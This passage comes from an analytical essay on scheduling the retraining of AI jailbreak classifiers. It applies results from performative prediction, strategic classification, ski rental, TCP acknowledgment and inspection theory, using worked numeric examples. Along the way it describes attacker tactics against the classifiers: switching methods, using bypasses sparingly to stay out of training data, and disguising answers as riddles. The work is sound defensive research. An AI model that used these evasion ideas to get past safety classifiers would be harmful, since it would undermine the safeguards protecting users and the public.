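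They found conditions under which repeated retraining settles at a stable model. Roughly, a small change in the model has to cause only a small change in the data. For example, if a company moves the boundary between allowed and blocked prompts by 10 units, and attackers' reactions make each retraining move it half as far as the last, the moves are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the boundary settles after moving 20 units in total. If the reactions instead make each move 20% larger than the last, the moves are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and the boundary never settles.

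Jailbreakers are unlikely to react so smoothly. When a retrained classifier blocks one method, an attacker may switch to a different one, so a small change in the model can cause a large change in the data. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of how people respond to algorithms, notes that performative prediction relies on smoothness assumptions, whereas other approaches model what people want. The review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes many extensions, including to several competing learners, but their convergence results still depend on regularity assumptions of this kind.

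Two newer results need weaker assumptions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that learners reach stability if they keep their regret low, meaning that over time they do almost as well as the best single model in hindsight. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers cases where the model strongly influences the data. It assumes that part of what the model predicts, such as the intrinsic quality of an item in a recommendation system, does not depend on the model. Retraining then converges in the direction of that part if the training is suitably regularised, usually by penalising extreme models.

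Jailbreaks may have a similar stable part. Attackers can reword a prompt freely, but they still need the harmful information in the answer. This is a reason to expect classifiers that screen answers to age more slowly than ones that screen only prompts. But attackers can also disguise answers, as in the riddle about hydrochloric acid, which makes the stable part harder to detect.

A stable classifier isn't necessarily a good one. If it misses 30% of the attacks people choose in response to it, and no other classifier would do better on those attacks, retraining won't change it. A different classifier might have led people to choose attacks that were easier to catch, but repeated retraining on current data gives the company no reason to try it.

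### Who adapts to whom

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the two sides adapt at different speeds, and uses a spam filter as an example. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past it. If the company retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the current filter will soon be replaced, so spammers should choose emails that will do well against the filter the company trains in response.

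The slower side therefore leads, meaning it has to choose while expecting the other side to respond. Zrnic and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a company that updates much more slowly than the people it classifies ends up with the best outcome it could get by committing first. If the company updates much faster than they do, the result is instead the best outcome those people could get by committing first.

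Researchers have observed ride-hailing drivers logging out together so that the platform's pricing algorithm would detect a shortage and raise fares, then logging back in. The algorithm reacted quickly and predictably enough for drivers to exploit it. Attackers might similarly use a good bypass sparingly, because heavy use would put it into the next round of training data.

In one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, both sides prefer the people being classified to move first. The company uses a standard statistical classifier, and people want favourable scores but find it burdensome to change their behaviour, as when loan applicants take out extra credit cards to improve their credit ratings. This result probably doesn't carry over to jailbreakers, whose interests directly oppose the company's. When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the side that moves second never does worse than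 if it had moved first. Retraining faster than attackers adapt would then give the company the advantage of moving second, apart from the expense of retraining and whatever it teaches attackers.

Zrnic and colleagues assume that the company can choose to be the faster side because it has far more computing power and data. The automated searches described above make that less certain. If attackers need two days to adapt and the company needs a week to train, test and install a new version, the company has to be the slower side. It should then choose the version that will perform best after attackers have studied it, even if another version would catch more of last month's attacks.

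### Evidence from real attacks

Testing these models requires records of how attackers responded when a defender changed its schedule. In *When to Invest in Security?*, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) looked for more basic timing data in a public database of 5,856 data breaches. Of the 1,795 breaches that involved malware or hacking, only 150 had an exact time from break-in to discovery, which averaged 198 days, and only five had an exact time from break-in to data theft. They judged the data insufficient. Organisations fill in most of the timing fields voluntarily, so the 150 cases may not be typical.

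Long discovery times still support FlipIt's assumption that defenders often do not know they have lost control. These times do not show whether attackers would have given up if the victims had renewed their systems more often.

Studies of ageing detectors also leave open whether attackers are reacting to the detectors. The detectors of malware web addresses described earlier seemed to wear out, but their performance could decline in the same way whether malware authors were reacting to them or changing their software for other reasons. To find out which, researchers would need to compare the attacks that follow different updating schedules.

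An AI company could make that comparison by giving one group of paid testers a classifier retrained every week and an equally skilled group one retrained every two months, then recording how long each new bypass takes to find. If the first group's searches get shorter more quickly, those testers are learning from the frequent retraining. The company would learn little about deterrence this way, since it pays the testers to keep trying. To measure deterrence, it would have to vary the schedule on real traffic, perhaps between similar products, and count the attempts it can detect. It would also have to keep attackers from moving to whichever product was easier to attack.

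## Triggers that assume no law of deterioration

A company that hasn't run such experiments can't predict how its classifier will deteriorate under a new schedule, so it can't compute the best retraining interval. For decisions that must be made without a forecast, computer scientists have found rules whose cost never exceeds a fixed multiple of the cost of the best choice in hindsight.

### Renting or buying

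Suppose a flooded factory can rent a pump for $100 a day or buy one for $2,000, and nobody knows how long the flood will last. The manager can rent until the total rent equals the purchase price, then buy. If the flood ends within 20 days, the manager has paid the minimum. If it lasts longer, the manager pays $4,000, twice what it would have cost to buy a pump on the first day.

No other fixed rule has a better worst case. A fixed rule does worst when the flood ends just after the manager buys. A manager who buys after $1,000 of rent has then spent $3,000, three times what renting alone would have cost. One who buys after $4,000 of rent has spent $6,000, three times the $2,000 that buying at the start would have cost.

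Choosing the moment at random does better on average. If the purchase price is B, the manager should buy after a random amount of rent x between 0 and B, with probability density

e^(x/B) / (B(e − 1)).

The expected cost is then at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the minimum, however long the flood lasts. This bound holds because the length of the flood does not depend on the manager's choice.

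A manager can also use a forecast without fully trusting it. If it predicts a long flood, buying after $1,000 of rent costs 1.5 times the minimum if the forecast is right and at most three times if it is wrong. Textbooks usually present this problem with skis, and *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) studies it with forecasts that give a whole probability distribution but may be unreliable. A company could likewise let an old decay curve move the retraining date while limiting the damage if the curve no longer holds.

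### Retraining when the losses equal the cost

In *TCP Dynamic Acknowledgment Delay*, Dooly, Goldman and Scott (1998) studied a repeated version of this choice. A computer that receives data over the internet has to acknowledge each packet. One acknowledgement can cover every waiting packet, so delaying it saves messages but slows the connection. Their rule is to send an acknowledgement when the penalty for the total delay since the last one equals the penalty for sending another.

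These papers are not about classifiers, but the problem carries over if new attack variants take the place of packets and retraining takes the place of acknowledgement. Suppose variant j appears on day aⱼ and costs cⱼ a day until the next retraining, which costs K and stops every variant seen so far. The company should retrain on the first day t when

Σ cⱼ(t − aⱼ) = K,

adding up the variants that have appeared since the last retraining.

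For example, suppose retraining costs $20,000, and variants that each cost $1,000 a day appear on days 0, 4 and 6. The total loss is $4,000 by day 4, $8,000 by day 6 and $20,000 by day 10, when the company retrains. Losses and retraining then total $40,000. If no more variants appear, the best choice in hindsight was to retrain on day 6, for a total of $28,000. If attackers would have abandoned all three variants on day 10 anyway, the best choice was not to retrain, for a total of $20,000.

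The company never pays more than twice what the cheapest schedule would cost. *Online TCP Acknowledgment under General Delays* (Bhore, Pawłowski and Umboh, 2026) gives a short proof. Under the rule, each cycle costs 2K, with K in losses and K for the retraining. Any other schedule either retrains during that cycle, which costs K, or leaves the cycle's new variants working throughout, which also costs at least K.

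No fixed rule can guarantee a smaller multiple. In *Dynamic TCP Acknowledgment and Other Stories about e/(e − 1)*, Karlin, Kenyon and Randall (2003) found a randomised rule that lowers the expected multiple to 1.58. Seiden had already proved that no randomised rule can do better. For a classifier, this figure holds only if attackers do not adjust to the random choices, but they can usually tell when a retraining has happened.

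Where deterioration is steady, the cumulative trigger gives the same interval as replacement theory. If the monthly loss grows by a each month, the total after T months is aT²/2, which reaches K when T = √(2K/a), the square-root rule. The owner of the boiler described earlier could clean it whenever the fuel wasted since the last cleaning reached $8,000. The owner would then clean it every four months without needing to know how fast scale builds up. If the waste suddenly doubled, the next cleaning would come sooner without a new calculation.

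One version of Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's algorithm adds up losses and tunes its threshold on past data, which may save money while the future resembles the past. Setting the threshold equal to the retraining cost needs no past data and keeps the guarantee when the pattern changes.

### When losses are mispriced or have no price

The guarantee is more sensitive to pricing errors than the square-root rule is. A company that prices losses four times too low waits until the true loss is four times the retraining cost, and could pay up to five times the minimum. Pricing them four times too high has the same worst case. When deterioration is steady, either mistake adds only 25% to the cost. Detecting only a quarter of the losses has the same effect as pricing them four times too low.

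Most TCP software also limits how long a packet may wait. *Dynamic TCP Acknowledgement* (Karousatou, 2010) notes that Dooly and colleagues adapted their rule to such a limit and kept the factor of two. A company with an exposure limit could similarly retrain when its losses reach K or when the oldest variant reaches a deadline, whichever comes first. With a seven-day deadline, the company in the example would retrain on day 7 and pay $31,000.

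The decision is simpler if a company can set deadlines for fixing bypasses but can't put prices on them, as may be true of attacks involving biological weapons. The company should wait until a known bypass reaches its deadline, then retrain on every bypass found so far. Suppose a minor bypass with a 16-day deadline appears on day 0, and a serious one with a four-day deadline appears on day 5. The serious one is due on day 9, and retraining then fixes both.

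Even a schedule drawn up with full knowledge of future attacks would need at least this many retrainings to meet the deadlines. Each bypass that forces a retraining appears after the previous retraining, so the periods in which the company could fix these bypasses on time never overlap. Any schedule therefore needs a separate retraining for each of them.

### When losses do not add up

Under the cumulative trigger, three working bypasses count as three times as harmful as one. If the same attackers would use any of them, the second and third may add no harm. In the example, the loss would then be $1,000 a day from day 0, and the company would retrain on day 20. Dooly and colleagues showed that the factor of two still holds when only the longest wait in each batch counts, and that knowing when the next variant will arrive is then enough to reach the minimum cost.

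They also claimed the same factor for any loss that never falls as variants accumulate or time passes. Bhore and colleagues found a counterexample in which the loss between acknowledgements is capped. Suppose an insurer covers a company's losses beyond the first $20,000 between retrainings, and a variant costing $1,000 a day appears every 21 days. Under the rule, the company retrains 20 days after each variant appears, so ten variants cost it $400,000. Waiting for the tenth variant and retraining once would have cost $40,000.

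With more variants, the ratio grows in proportion to their number. Bhore and colleagues designed a different rule for such cases. It uses the cheapest schedule for the attacks seen so far to decide how much further loss to accept. Its ratio grows only with the logarithm of the number of variants, and no fixed rule can do substantially better.

### What hindsight leaves out

The company has to notice a variant before it can add up the losses it causes. If it discovered all three variants only on day 20, it would already have lost $50,000. Retraining that day would bring the total to $70,000, or 2.5 times the minimum.

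The trigger also wastes money when retraining cannot fix the problem. Suppose a variant uses a riddle that the classifier cannot detect from the information it receives. If the variant causes $1,000 in losses a day, it triggers a useless $20,000 retraining every 20 days, which doubles the attack's cost to the company. That total is still within a factor of two of the best retraining schedule, which is never to retrain, but a redesign that stopped the attack might cost much less than either.

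The guarantee holds against attackers who know the rule and choose the worst moments, because the proof allows variants to appear at any time. But it compares all schedules on the attacks that occurred, and a different schedule might have led to different attacks.

Suppose attackers are content with one bypass that costs the company $1,000 a day, but respond to each retraining by immediately finding three more. The rule then retrains about once a week, and the company pays $6,000 a day, when it would have paid $1,000 a day if it had left the first bypass alone. The rule still appears to meet its guarantee, because any other schedule would have cost at least $3,000 a day against the same list of attacks.

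Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that counts such reactions. Ordinary regret is the extra loss compared with the best alternative, with the opponent's behaviour held fixed. An algorithm can keep it low by provoking the opponent until every alternative looks equally bad. Policy regret instead compares the player's loss with what a constant action y would have cost if the player had used it from the start:

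Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y).

Here xₜ is the player's action in round t, and the loss fₜ can depend on every action up to then.

Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee that average policy regret shrinks towards zero against every opponent with unlimited memory. Such an opponent could punish the player forever for the first action. If the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds, the player can learn by repeating each action for more rounds than that. With a fixed set of actions, total policy regret then grows at most in proportion to the two-thirds power of the number of rounds, so playing eight times as many rounds halves the bound on average regret. A company comparing retraining intervals would have to keep each one long enough for attackers to stop reacting to the previous one.

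Attackers' reactions can also make the cumulative trigger perform better than its guarantee. In the deterrence example in the previous section, attackers gave up unless they could use each bypass for at least five days. Under the cumulative trigger, losses of $5,000 a day would reach the $20,000 cost of retraining after four days. Attackers who knew this would give up, so the company would have no losses to trigger retraining.

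Using a bypass sparingly would not help attackers whose gains are proportional to the harm they do, because the trigger limits the harm rather than the number of days the bypass lasts. But if the company could see only half the harm, a bypass would last eight days and the attackers would come back.

### Inspecting when a failure could come at any time

A company that can't see its losses as they occur has to inspect for them. The inspection formula given earlier requires the rate at which new bypasses appear. In 1961, Derman found a schedule that minimizes the worst possible cost without using that rate. *Minimax Inspection Strategies for Single Unit Systems* (Beichelt, 1981) describes and extends it.

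Suppose an inspection costs c_i, a hidden failure costs c_u a day until an inspection finds it, and the equipment will leave service on day H. Inspection k should take place on day

t_k = kH/(n + 1) + (c_i / 2c_u) × k(n − k + 1),

where n, the number of inspections before day H, is the largest whole number for which n(n + 1) is less than 2c_uH/c_i.

Suppose a company will replace its classifier in 100 days, an inspection costs $10,000, and a hidden bypass costs $1,000 a day. To minimize its worst-case cost, the company should inspect on days 40, 70, 90 and 100. The gaps between inspections shrink from 40 days to 10 so that the worst case costs the same in each. A bypass that starts on the first day costs $40,000 before the company finds it, plus $10,000 for one inspection, for a total of $50,000. One that starts just after day 90 costs $10,000, plus $40,000 for four inspections, which is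 the same total. With inspections every 25 days, the worst case would cost $65,000.

If the company knows only the average time μ until a failure, it should inspect at regular intervals of √(μc_i/c_u). In the earlier inspection example, the interval is about three weeks instead of one month. If bypasses appear at a constant rate, the shorter interval adds only about 6% to the cost.

Knowing nothing about lifetimes is much worse when failures recur. Beichelt notes that if the owner replaces each failed item, losses grow linearly, and the distribution of lifetimes is completely unknown, the rule with the best worst case is never to inspect or replace anything. In the worst case, each new item fails as soon as it is installed, so replacing it achieves nothing. To use this approach for repeated repairs, a company therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how long a repair lasts on average.

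### Learning the interval from experience

A company could instead try several intervals and learn which is cheapest. *When to Reset Your Keys* (Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra, 2016) gives a method for doing this with security updates such as password changes. In its version of FlipIt, the attacker sees each update and immediately begins a new attack. The time each attack takes to succeed is drawn independently from one distribution, which the defender does not know. At the next update, the defender learns when the attack succeeded, but only if it did.

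A long interval also provides information about shorter ones. If the defender waits ten weeks and learns that the attack succeeded after four, it can work out what would have happened with a three-week or six-week interval. The method therefore repeats the longest candidate interval, estimates the cost of all the others from the same records, discards those that are clearly too expensive, and starts again with the rest.

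Over N updates with m candidate intervals, the regret of Zheng and colleagues' method compared with the best fixed interval grows no faster than log(N(m + 1)) + m. If the interval can take any value in a range, the bound is proportional to N^(2/3). In both cases, the average regret per update shrinks towards zero as N grows. In simulations with artificial attack times, the method had lower long-term regret than earlier methods that made less use of information about shorter intervals.

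The proven version needs far more updates than one classifier will ever have. With 19 candidates from one to ten weeks and a plan for 10,000 updates, its formula requires nearly 3,000 ten-week intervals, or more than 560 years, before it discards a single candidate. Zheng and colleagues have in mind large online services, which can pool records from thousands of users who face similar attacks. A company gets only one observation per classifier update, because a new version usually goes to everyone at once, whereas a new password protects one account.

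Zheng and colleagues also consider attackers who stay away when the interval is too short to make an attack worthwhile. Results from a long interval don't show what would happen at intervals short enough to deter these attackers, so the method has to try short intervals separately. This would correct the mistake of the planner in the previous section, who never tried a six-day interval. But the attackers in this model consider only the current round and don't get faster with practice. If attackers do get faster, old records make long intervals look safer than they are.

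| Rule | What it needs | What a classifier operator has |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain when losses reach K | Every variant's start date and daily loss; repairs that work | Some variants, often found late; usable prices for frequent harms such as scams |
| Retrain at the first deadline | Every bypass's start date and a deadline for it; repairs that work | Reported bypasses and severity ratings |
| Inspect on Derman's schedule | An end date, the loss per day, and inspections that find every failure | Sometimes a planned replacement date; testers who miss some bypasses |
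| Learn the interval | Many updates, the date each attack succeeded, and attackers who do not change | Few updates, incomplete dates, and attackers who may learn |

After retraining a classifier, a company can fill in some of the missing dates by running the new version over stored conversations. The new version detects attacks that the old one missed, so the results can show when a bypass was first used and how often, as far back as the company's records go.
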